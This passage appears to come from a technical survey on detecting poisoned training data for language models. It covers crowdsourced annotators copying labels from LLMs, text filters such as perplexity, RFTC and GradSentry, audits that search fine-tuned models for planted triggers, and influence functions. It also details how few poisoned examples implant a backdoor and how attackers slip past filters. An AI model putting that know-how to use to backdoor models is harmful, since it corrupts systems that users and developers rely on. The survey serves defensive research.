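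Colluders defeat the rule because it rewards any shared information, whether or not it concerns the item. Two people who copy the same list of random answers score more than twice as much as two honest people. A saboteur who works alone also escapes detection if the sabotage is rare. An annotator who inverts a random 2% of labels would score 0.197 instead of 0.205, a difference much smaller than the chance variation of about 0.05 in a score based on 180 items.

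### Annotators who copy from language models

Annotators who use language models can easily give the same answers without conspiring. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers in natural language processing and related fields between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had noticed workers using language models. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some less experienced researchers missed it.

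These figures count the researchers who noticed the problem, so they don't show how many workers caused it. Earlier studies cited in the survey estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of workers used language models for writing tasks. The survey may overrepresent concerned researchers, since anyone could choose to take part. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill it in.

Most detection was informal. Of the 44 researchers, 64% cited an AI-like writing style and 64% cited unusually fast completion. About a third noticed that several workers had submitted very similar answers. Only five used automated detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider no more reliable than subjective judgement. Nine had workers who admitted, unprompted, to using an AI tool. When they found AI-generated answers, 57% of the researchers excluded them, while 14% kept them without special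 treatment.

When annotators answer by clicking, there is no writing style or formatting to reveal copied labels, and these labels can be accurate enough to pass gold questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the peer-prediction rule. The developer also has a language model label the items, groups the items by the model's label, and applies the rule within each group. The final score is the average across groups, weighted by group size.

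In the earlier example, suppose the language model is also right 90% of the time, makes its errors independently of people, and gives the developer the same labels the copiers submit.

| Annotator | Partner | Ordinary score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Copier | Honest | 0.20 | 0 |
| Copier | Copier | 0.38 | 0 |

The ordinary rule cannot distinguish a copier from an honest annotator when the partner is honest, and it rewards copiers who are paired with each other. But within a group, a copier gives the same answer to every item, and so matches the partner as often on different items as on the same one. Honest annotators keep part of their score because they notice the model's mistakes.

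Real copiers may use a different model from the developer's, or get different answers from the same one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method resists every cheating strategy if the developer's model labels account for nearly all of the correlation between copied labels and the truth, and between different copiers' labels. This condition generally did not hold when they tested it with five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Labels from separate runs of the same model remained correlated even after the researchers controlled for a third run.

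When the developer and the copiers used the same model, only a weaker condition held. Two people's labels were more closely related to each other than a copier's labels were to a person's or another copier's. This condition is enough to protect against what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which annotators answer some items honestly and guess or copy the rest without considering them. It does not protect against someone who works out the honest answer and then decides whether to submit it, as a saboteur would. Zhang and colleagues say detecting such cheating may require checking many answers against the truth.

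They tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that crowd workers had labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on the preference comparisons in MultiPref. They replaced up to 20% of the annotators with cheaters who copied GPT-4, up to 20% with cheaters who guessed at random and up to 20% with cheaters who nearly always gave the most common label. The table gives the average AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheater. Ranking annotators at random would score 0.5.

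| Task | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping by the model's labels added one or two points on the first three tasks and 15 on preferences. It also made bad results less likely. In the worst tenth of preference runs, AUC was 0.77 or lower with grouping and 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing, with ordinary correlated agreement. The Dawid–Skene model also worked well when copiers were few or used different models, because the copiers' answers stood out from the crowd's.

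An AUC of 0.85 still leaves many honest people ranked below cheaters, so the score is better for choosing whom to review than whom to dismiss. Some of the original annotators may have been cheating too, which would make the method look worse than it is. A developer who doesn't know which model the copiers use can calculate the score with several models and take the lowest. Labelling half of the items with the model was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

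The five models were already old when the survey of researchers ended. If newer models match people's preferences more closely, honest annotators will add less to the model's labels, and the gap that the method relies on will shrink. Zhang and colleagues also sketch an extension to written text, in which GPT-4 turns each text into a list of 19 features, but they call it a preliminary step.

### Low effort and deliberate sabotage

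If a developer pays annotators according to their results on these checks, a spammer who fails gold questions, contradicts earlier answers or scores zero when compared with other annotators earns less than someone who makes an effort. The developer can therefore expect fewer spammers.

The payment models assume that annotators care only about pay and effort, but a saboteur with an outside sponsor is also paid to change what the model learns. Suppose the annotator from before, who is always wrong on 2% of the work, would earn a $100 bonus for passing the 20-question test. The sabotage raises the chance of failing from 1.6% to 4.5%, which costs the annotator about $3 on average. Under a linear contract with $100 at stake, it costs about $2. The sponsor has to pay only slightly more than the expected loss to make sabotage worthwhile.

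The developer could increase the penalty by dismissing anyone who fails the test. For an annotator who expects to earn $20,000 from the work, the additional risk of failing would then cost nearly $600 in expected earnings. But this rule would also dismiss about one in 63 honest annotators each time the test is given.

The checks do limit how much poison each saboteur can supply at low risk, because nearly all of their work has to be good. Someone who poisons 2% of 1,000 preference labels supplies 20 poisoned labels, so an attack that needs 2,100 would take 105 such people. With written instruction–response pairs, one person may be enough, since the Llama results of Souly and colleagues suggest that 20 poisoned examples can work.

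## Screening the text of instruction–response pairs

If one person can write enough poisoned pairs to change a model, the developer needs a way to check pairs that nobody else has labelled. Text filters do this by scoring each pair before training. Every filter relies on a guess about how poisoned pairs differ from honest ones. They may be unusual, repetitive, low-quality or harmful, or they may stand out in a language model's internal representations.

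### Unusual text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags the texts with the highest perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads as garbled or unnatural.

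*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) ranked a training set by perplexity and found only 18 of 50 poisoned examples among the 622 with the highest perplexity, about 9% of the data. Many harmless examples also ranked high because their language was complex.

ONION applies the same idea to single words. It deletes each word in turn and flags those whose removal makes the text more predictable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tried it on three datasets in which the trigger was a rare word. They set the threshold at zero, so any improvement in predictability counted. ONION caught every poisoned pair but also flagged between 59% and 85% of the clean ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, used ONION against a trigger that was a biblical writing style, which doesn't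 depend on any one word. The attack still succeeded on more than 92% of test prompts.

Poisoned responses written by a language model can have lower perplexity than clean ones. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), generated responses that promoted an invented organisation averaged a perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean responses. A filter that removed the highest values would mostly have removed honest work. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared 100 poisoned and 100 clean reasoning traces, which are the steps a model learns to write out before answering. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

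Perplexity works better when the poison contradicts what the model has already learned. Wan and colleagues removed half of their mislabelled examples with a filter that ranked examples by training loss, which is the logarithm of the response's perplexity. The filter's success depends on when the loss is measured, because every example has a high loss early in training, and the loss on poisoned examples falls later as the model learns them.

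Other anomaly detectors learn what typical text in a dataset looks like and flag text that differs from it. Furukawa and Oprea tested three of them on their mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean pairs. CVDD learns vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a model on artificial language tasks, and SIK works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. After removing duplicate texts, they ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the whole pairs, and flagged the most anomalous 2%. They also asked a language model to judge the whole pairs. The table gives the F1 scores.

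| Method | Instructions | Responses | Whole pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Model as judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the nine detector runs found no poison. The best run, CVDD on responses, had a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%, so it missed most of the poison and most of its flags were wrong. CVDD probably did better on responses because the poisoned responses were mathematical questions, while a typical clean response was a worked solution.

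Removing 39% of this poison might not have weakened the attack much. With the same mathematical data, 50 poisoned records made the 14-billion-parameter model reproduce 8.84% of other contributors' questions nearly word for word, compared with 8.44% for 100 records.

The test also removed duplicates, which hid an obvious clue from the detectors. The attack used only five topics and one request template, so the 100 poisoned pairs contained just five different instructions, each repeated about 20 times. Counting identical instructions might have found more poison than any of the detectors did, but it would fail if the attacker varied the wording, and it would also flag honest contributors who submitted several solutions to the same problem.

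### Repetitive responses

Chen and colleagues built their own filter around repetition in the responses. They reasoned that an attacker can disguise a trigger in many ways but usually wants the model to produce one particular output. Their method, called RFTC, has five steps:

1. Give the instruction to a small reference model from another source and record its answer.
2. Split the submitted response into sentences. For each sentence, calculate the percentage of its two-word sequences that also occur in the reference answer. If the lowest percentage is below 10, treat the pair as suspicious.
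3. Turn each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary. In the basic version, the entry is the number of times the word occurs in the response, multiplied by ln(N / N_w), where N is the number of responses and N_w is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more.
4. Group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its members. Try up to ten clusters and choose the number beyond which adding more barely reduces the distances.
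5. Calculate the average distance between each cluster's members and its centre. Keep the most spread-out cluster as clean and discard the others.

In one of their examples, the poisoned response is a correct translation followed by "Get out of my way!" The reference translation contains none of that sentence's two-word sequences, so the pair scores zero however good the rest of the translation is. The words that poisoned responses share then bring their vectors close together, while the vectors of honest translations of different texts stay far apart.

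Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B, using two Chinese–English translation datasets and a question-answering dataset, CoQA. The triggers were rare words, combinations of interjections, or a particular sentence structure, and poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the data. In the nine main tests, RFTC caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, and its false-positive rate rounded to zero. The attacks succeeded on 80% to 99% of test prompts without a defence and on none after filtering.

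RFTC's false-positive rate was higher when the data contained no poison. On clean versions of the three datasets, it discarded 4.74%, 0.04% and 9.42% of the pairs. This happens because the last step keeps only one cluster, so the method discards clean pairs whenever k-means divides them into several clusters. A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset contains poison should expect losses of this size.

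The method can also miss poison when there is little of it. When rare-word poison made up 1% of a sample of 10,000 pairs, recall fell to 65.4%, compared with about 99% for the other two kinds of trigger at the same rate. The rare-word attack used three different added sentences, and one of the three groups may have ended up in the cluster the method kept. At that recall, about 35 poisoned pairs would remain in the training data, and the Llama results of Souly and colleagues suggest that this can be enough for a working trigger.

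Both stages are necessary. The reference model alone flagged 11% to 15% of clean pairs. Clustering alone flagged 23% to 44% of them when 1% of the sample was poisoned, and it needed more than 256 gigabytes of memory on the full dataset. The reference model can be small. The one used for translation had 78 million parameters, and a model with 610 million flagged only slightly fewer clean pairs in the first stage.

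RFTC takes little compute. It needed about 203 billion GPU arithmetic operations per pair, compared with 1,103 billion for ONION and almost 52,000 billion for a method that rewrites each instruction and compares the model's answers.

### Poison that does not form a cluster

The added sentence has to make up a substantial part of the response. Suppose that every word has equal weight, no word occurs twice in a response, and two poisoned responses share only a five-word sentence. If the software scales each vector to length one, the squared distance between them is

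2 × (1 − 5/m), where m is the number of words in each response.

Two responses with no words in common have a squared distance of 2. For 17-word translations with the added sentence, the squared distance falls to 1.41, which is a clear difference. For 305-word answers it falls only to 1.97, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. Splitting responses into sentences helps the first stage but not the clustering, because the method converts whole responses into vectors.

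Other poisoned examples have no sentence in common. Slanted opinions that are worded differently, like those in *Best-of-Venom*, may share only the name of a company, and poems that all mention the same animal, as in *PoisonForge*, would share little more. The poisoned responses of Furukawa and Oprea are different mathematical questions, and those of Wan and colleagues are labels that many clean examples also use.

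The reference model also causes a problem with open-ended instructions. Two good translations of a sentence usually share some phrases, but two good poems on the same subject may share none, so the first stage would flag nearly everything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging responses to open-ended tasks remains difficult. Honest data can be repetitive too. Near-identical refusals to harmful requests would form a compact cluster, and RFTC might discard the examples that teach the model to refuse.

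### Low-quality or harmful text

A language model used as a judge can apply written criteria to each instruction–response pair, so it does not rely on poison having particular wording. The judge in Furukawa and Oprea's test checked whether each pair served the intended task, answered the request, was safe, protected private information, and respected the model's safeguards. It was supposed to reject any pair that clearly failed any of these checks.

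Its recall was 4.1% and its precision 1.7%, or about four poisoned pairs among roughly 235 flagged. This is surprising because the first rule limited the dataset to solving mathematical or coding problems, and the prompt specified that mathematical vocabulary alone was not enough. The instructions in the poisoned pairs were to write a question, not solve one, so a strict reading of the rule would have excluded them. A more explicit rule might have worked better, but the developer would have had to anticipate this kind of poison to write it.

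The effectiveness of filters for harmful language depends even more on the attacker's choice of message. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, a toxicity detector gave both the promotional responses and the clean ones a score of 0%. A second detector, which measures attitudes towards social groups, classified 61.4% of the clean responses as negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. In *Thought-Transfer*, language models asked to rate reasoning traces could not reliably separate poisoned traces from clean ones.

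Like a human reviewer, a model that reads one pair at a time can't tell that the same slant recurs in a hundred others.

### Internal representations

A language model represents each text as long lists of numbers called activations. Two pairs with different wording may still have similar activations. Researchers first used activations to find poisoned examples in the training data of classifiers, where each example has a label such as "dog" or "cat".

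Spectral Signatures, from 2018, takes the activations of all examples with the same label and finds the direction in which they vary most. If h_i is the activation vector of example i, μ is the average vector and v is that direction, the example's score is

((h_i − μ) · v)².

Poisoned examples get high scores if they share a strong feature that clean ones lack, because that feature accounts for much of the variation. Activation Clustering, from 2019, divides the activations for each label into groups and looks for a group that appears poisoned. Both methods use activations from a model already trained on the suspect data. They also rely on labels, which most instruction–response pairs do not have.

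Newer methods examine gradients instead. A pair's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, and the developer can calculate it before fine-tuning begins. A method called GraCeFul clusters the gradients of all pairs and treats the smaller cluster as poison. GradSentry, the method of Zhao and colleagues, scores each pair separately. It calculates the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and finds the 16 largest singular values of a portion of it. Each singular value σ_j measures the strength of the gradient in one direction. The score is

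H = −Σ p_j ln p_j / ln 16, where p_j = σ_j / Σσ.

H is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that clean pairs mostly reinforce patterns the model already has, while poisoned pairs must also teach it a new association, which spreads the gradient out. GradSentry therefore flags pairs with a high H. It places the threshold at the dip between the clean and poisoned peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

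In tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, each with 10% of its pairs poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned pair and reduced the attack success rate to zero. On one dataset, WebQA, its F1 score was only 70% to 73%, so slightly more than half of the flagged pairs were poisoned. It wrongly flagged about 8% to 10% of the clean pairs. If that rate stayed the same in a dataset with 1% poison, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

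Scoring is fast enough to be practical, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per pair, or between three and eight minutes for 10,000 pairs. The results are harder to interpret because every attack in the test taught the model to add the same text, an invitation to click on a malicious link. A search for repeated sentences should find that poison without calculating any gradients, so the test doesn't show whether a high H would reveal subtler poison.

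### Filters with few false alarms

*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) required filters to keep nearly all clean data. The study came from the London research programme LASR Labs and had not yet been peer reviewed. Its attacker is an insider who knows the defences and hides the poison in training meant to shorten a model's answers. The attacker secretly aims to make the model favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

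The researchers tried three filters. A GPT-5-mini judge first looked for suspicious themes across the whole dataset, then checked each sample against them. A word-frequency filter flagged samples containing words that were unusually common in the suspect dataset compared with a clean reference dataset. A semantic filter flagged samples whose nearest neighbours by embedding were in the suspect dataset rather than the reference one. As a control, they removed about 10% of the samples at random.

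The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples that each method removed. The first two rows cover instruction–response pairs, and the other three cover prompts for reinforcement learning, where the model writes the responses.

| Poisoned data | Random removal | Judge | Word frequency | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs favouring turkeys (100% of data) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Pairs favouring the UK (100%) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
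| Prompts about turkeys (25%) | 7 | 19 | 32 | 68 |
| Specially written prompts about the UK (25%) | 7 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Existing prompts about the UK (50%) | 8 | 23 | 6 | 11 |

The filters flagged at most 3% of the clean data, where there was any, except in one run, where the judge flagged 16%. But they were almost useless on the poisoned pairs, which contained no open reference to turkeys or the UK, and filtering did not reduce the effect of those pairs on the trained model. For the prompts about the UK, the model's preference fell about as much after random removal as after filtering.

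The semantic filter's 68% on prompts about turkeys shows that it can work when the attacker's subject is rare. Turkeys appeared in 0.1% of the ordinary dataset and the UK in 2.2%, which may be why prompts about the UK stood out less. An attack promoting a well-known company or politician would probably be hard to detect, like the UK one.

These figures come from datasets with extreme amounts of poison. A crowd contributor would rarely supply a quarter of a dataset, let alone all of it, and themes across the whole dataset should be harder to find when only 1% of it is poisoned.

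Draganov and colleagues also ran the filters on a clean dataset of harmful prompts, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. They had set both the word-frequency filter and the semantic filter to flag 10% of clean samples, but the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% and the semantic filter flagged 13.6%. A threshold chosen on general instructions can therefore fail badly on specialised data, so a developer needs clean examples of the same type to set it.

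### Comparing filters by what they assume

The scores in these studies come from different attacks, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The next table lists each result with the poison used to produce it.

| Filter | Source of result | What the filter expects | Poison in the test | Recall | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Chen and colleagues | An out-of-place word | Rare-word triggers | 100% | 59–85% |
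| RFTC | Chen and colleagues | Repeated output text | A few fixed sentences | 96–100% in main tests | 0%, or up to 9% with no poison |
| GradSentry | Zhao and colleagues | A widely spread gradient | One fixed text with a link | 100% | About 8–10% on WebQA |
| CVDD on responses | Furukawa and Oprea | Text unlike the rest | Varied mathematical questions | 39% | About 1% |
| Model as judge | Furukawa and Oprea | A broken rule | Requests for mathematical questions | 4% | About 5% |
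| Semantic neighbours | Draganov and colleagues | An unusual subject | Prompts about turkeys or the UK | 6–68% | 0–1% |

Differences in the poison probably explain more of the gap between RFTC's near-perfect recall and the poor results of Furukawa and Oprea than differences in the filters do. In the RFTC tests, the attacker appends a sentence that is unrelated to the instruction and appears in many responses. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, each poisoned response is a sensible answer to its instruction and belongs to the same field as the clean data. No one appears to have tested RFTC on this second kind of poison, which contains little repeated output text for it to detect.

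Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested GraCeFul, and their results show how much the choice of attack can matter. On WebQA, with one fixed output, it caught about 89% of the poisoned pairs and flagged almost no clean ones. On CoQA, where two of the three attacks used three fixed outputs, it caught 67% to 100% of the poisoned pairs but also flagged 17% to 21% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues blame the CoQA results on GraCeFul's assumption that there is only one trigger. The datasets also differed, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

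A developer could run several filters to catch different kinds of poison, but their false alarms add up. Three filters that each flag 5% of clean pairs would together flag about 14% if their mistakes were independent. The developer could sensibly start with repeated instructions and sentences, because finding them takes little computation and a person can easily check them. Weak scores such as CVDD's may become more useful if the developer sums them over all pairs from one account. Neither approach helps with poison that leaves no visible trace in the text.

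## Using the trained model to find the poison

Poison does harm only by changing the trained model, so a developer can also look for it there. The developer first audits the model for unwanted behaviour, then uses influence scores to trace that behaviour to the training examples that caused it. If both steps succeed, the developer can delete those examples and retrain before anyone uses the model.

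### Comparing the model with its base model

An auditor usually doesn't know what an attacker taught the model or which requests trigger that behavior. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) narrows the search by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. It looks for attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, where the model inserts content the attacker chose whenever it does a particular task.

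The method starts from a list of 141 candidate tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The base model generates a continuation of up to 64 tokens for every prompt. The auditor then runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on each prompt and its continuation, and records each model's next-token probabilities at every position. Because both models process the same text, any difference in these probabilities comes from fine-tuning.

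The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures that difference. If p is the fine-tuned model's probability for a token, q is the base model's and m is the average of the two, then

D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

where the sums cover all possible tokens. D is 0 when the models agree completely and about 0.69 when they have no likely tokens in common. If the base model gives "Spain" 90% and "Peru" 10%, while the fine-tuned model gives each 50%, D is about 0.10. A task's score is the average of D over all its positions and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to the second stage.

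Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high score does not show that anyone poisoned a task. In the main test, the top-ranked task was always either the poisoned one or one of the same two innocent tasks. The second stage therefore samples up to 90 responses per task from each model and searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never occur in the base model's. Each string must also contain a word that is not in the prompt. If one of these strings appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the method reports the model as poisoned and names the task.

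After fine-tuning, one of the test models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems, while the base model mentioned it in none.

### Results on poisoned and clean models

Sun and colleagues audited 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The target task was writing a short verse, a long narrative or a turn in a dialogue. The planted content was a fixed word or name, a fixed sentence, or any member of a category, such as the countries of Central America.

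The method reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54% overall. The table shows how each stage performed on the Llama models. The last column gives the second stage's results when the researchers supplied the task to examine.

| Poisoned examples | Models | Target task in top three | Planted content detected, given the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 18 | 15 |
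| 30 | 36 | 25 | 24 |
| 50 | 36 | 30 | 25 |

Many of the missed attacks had barely worked. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses, and the method identified the task for 45 of them, compared with 11 of the other 55. The link between success and detection is close partly because the researchers used 60% as the threshold for both. A developer might also care about an attack that works on 40% of prompts, but the method would usually miss it.

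It flagged one of 30 clean models, a Qwen model that often wrote "make sure" when summarising dialogues. In a second set of 48 clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on which responses it sampled. The false positive rate may be higher on other models, since Sun and colleagues designed some filtering rules after looking at false positives on their own clean models. Even with one false positive per 30 clean models, slightly more than half of the flagged models would be clean if one fine-tuned model in 20 were poisoned.

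Both stages are needed to keep false positives this low. When the researchers skipped the ranking and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. When they kept strings that the base model also used, the second stage found suspicious content in 28 of the 30 clean models.

### Where the comparison fails

Crowdsourced datasets often cover many tasks, which makes the ranking harder. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks, instead of the 20 used in the main test, the method identified the target for at most two of them, down from eight. Searching the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought the number back to eight, but the second stage had to generate 3.3 times as much text. With ordinary chat data as the clean examples, searching the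 top three was enough to identify eight.

The list of candidate tasks also has to include the target task. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Rewording the prompts reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks worked less well on the new wording.

An attacker can avoid the string search by varying the planted content. One attack rotated through five names for the same target, so no single name reached the 60% threshold, although the attack as a whole did. Another avoided the search by planting the word "birds" in poems, where the base model already used it. Slanted opinions like those in *Best-of-Venom* would probably escape the search too.

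Access to the models' internal activations did not help. The next-token probabilities placed the target task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 25 and 29 for two measures based on activations. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens worked about as well as the full distribution, so a customer could run the audit through a service that returns only those probabilities.

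The audit also worked when training updated every parameter. Of 72 such models, 16 learned the attack well enough to count as successful, and the audit identified the target task for 15 of them. All 16 were trained at the higher of the learning rates tested. This supports the suspicion that a low learning rate, and not only the number of parameters, weakened the full-parameter attacks in *PoisonForge*.

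### Searching for a trigger

Other audits scan for a trigger string. Sun and colleagues ran one such scanner on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none, because the trigger in those attacks is a whole task rather than a string.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study attacks that mostly have a trigger string. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 poisoned models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Most were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, far more than one contributor would normally supply.

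The simplest search tested was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared, which takes about 3.6 million responses for one model and one behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-guided searches never recovered it.

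Hughes and colleagues always included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, two advantages that a real auditor would lack. A list of single tokens would also miss most triggers of several words. A trigger based on a topic may be easier to find, because the auditor does not have to guess the exact words. One model trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%.

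Many other strings produced the same behaviour as the planted triggers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to label harmful requests "safe" when its trigger was present, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant little. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 53% of harmful requests when given the median random token. On another Qwen model, 344 candidates scored higher than the trigger.

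A high score therefore shows that the behaviour is easy to bring out, but does not prove that somebody planted a trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, but this is weak evidence of poisoning, since benign fine-tuning can have the same effect.

The paper proposes a second measurement to separate planted triggers from other effective strings. It estimates how strongly the input is coupled to the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusal, with and without the candidate string. Most planted triggers reduced this coupling to 80% of its normal level or less, while most other effective strings did not. The paper gives a cut-off of 70% when describing the method but uses 80% in the results, so the measurement needs to be tested on new models with a threshold fixed beforehand.

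### From a behaviour to the examples that caused it

If an audit returns the planted content, the second step may be easy, because the developer can search the training data for that text. *Localize-and-Detect* listed the exact content for 25 of the 72 Llama models whose planted content was a fixed word, name or sentence. Words outside the planted content can also help. One model that had learned to mention Central American countries also overused "shiny", which occurred in three of its ten poisoned training responses and in none of the 1,000 clean examples.

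A text search fails when poisoned examples share a slant but no particular words. The most direct alternative is to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes, but a dataset of 15,000 examples would require 15,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of each run from a model that has already been trained.

The developer first needs a validation set, which is a small collection of examples that shows the behaviour of interest. Let θ be the model's parameters after training, ℓ_i the loss on training example i, and L the loss on the validation set. A loss is low when the model predicts the given answers well. The influence of example i on the validation loss is

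influence(i) = −∇L(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **∇ℓ_i** is the gradient of the example's loss, which describes how the example pulls on the parameters.
- **H** is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how firmly the training data as a whole holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ turns the example's pull into an estimated shift in the parameters.
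- **∇L** turns that shift into a change in the validation loss.

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would increase the validation loss. Poisoned examples should therefore have high positive scores if the validation set shows good behaviour, and strongly negative scores if it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and its loss on a training number x is ½(θ − x)². Nine clean examples are 0 and one poisoned example is 10, so the trained value of θ is their average, 1. H is 1, and the only validation example is 0, so ∇L is also 1. The poisoned example's gradient is 1 − 10 = −9, so its influence is 9. Each clean example has an influence of −1.

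The influence scores rank the examples correctly but overestimate how much deleting the poisoned example lowers the validation loss. To estimate the effect of deleting an example, the developer divides its influence by the number of examples and reverses the sign. For the poisoned example, this formula predicts a reduction of 0.9, but the actual reduction is 0.5. The formula is exact only for very small changes in an example's weight.

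### Why the scores need approximations

The developer cannot calculate the formula exactly for a language model because the Hessian is too large. It has one row and one column for every parameter that training adjusts. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model using LoRA, which limited the adjustable parameters to about 42 million. The Hessian would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. At four bytes per entry, it would take 7 petabytes to store, and the developer would then have to invert it.

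The theory also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks generally do not meet these conditions, and their Hessians may have no usable inverse, so practical methods add a small constant to make the calculation stable.

Min and colleagues use an approximation called DataInf, which replaces the inverse Hessian with an average of much simpler matrices, one for each training example. The calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. They also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving those dot products. For 100,000 examples, this reduces storage from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes.

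Other methods drop the Hessian. LESS compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training and averages their similarity. All these shortcuts add error, and for large models nobody can calculate the exact scores needed to measure it, so researchers instead test the methods by planting bad examples and counting how many each method finds.

### Recovering flipped preference labels

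Min and colleagues flipped some of the labels in sets of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one set, they flipped 6.56% of the labels, or 984, to favour longer responses, which is also the aim of the attack in *RLHFPoison*. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour responses that flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

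The validation sets showed the opposite preferences. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was helpful and short, and the flattery set had 171 in which it was helpful and objective.

Influence scores separated flipped labels from unflipped ones with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Outlier detectors, which measured either how far an example was from the validation set or how uncertain the reward model was, reached about 0.6. Min and colleagues also asked language models to choose the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false-positive rate, recall with influence scores was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's for length and 14.8% higher for flattery. It was 25.6% higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's for length and 11.9% higher for flattery.

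A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still produces many false flags when few labels are bad. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that caught half of the 984 flipped labels would also flag about 12% of the others. That would give 492 correct flags and about 1,640 false ones, a precision of 23%.

The scores are also useful for cleaning accidental errors out of preference data. Min and colleagues applied the length test to Anthropic's original labels and had people review the 100 with the most harmful scores. The reviewers judged 47 labels wrong and 38 correct, and considered the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100, only 13 were wrong.

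### Scores that change between training runs

Influence scores also depend on chance. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped two examples in the training order of a small image classifier and left the rest unchanged. Several established methods gave the same example a high score when the model saw it early in training and a much lower one when the model saw it later. A developer who deletes examples based on one run's scores may therefore delete the wrong ones.

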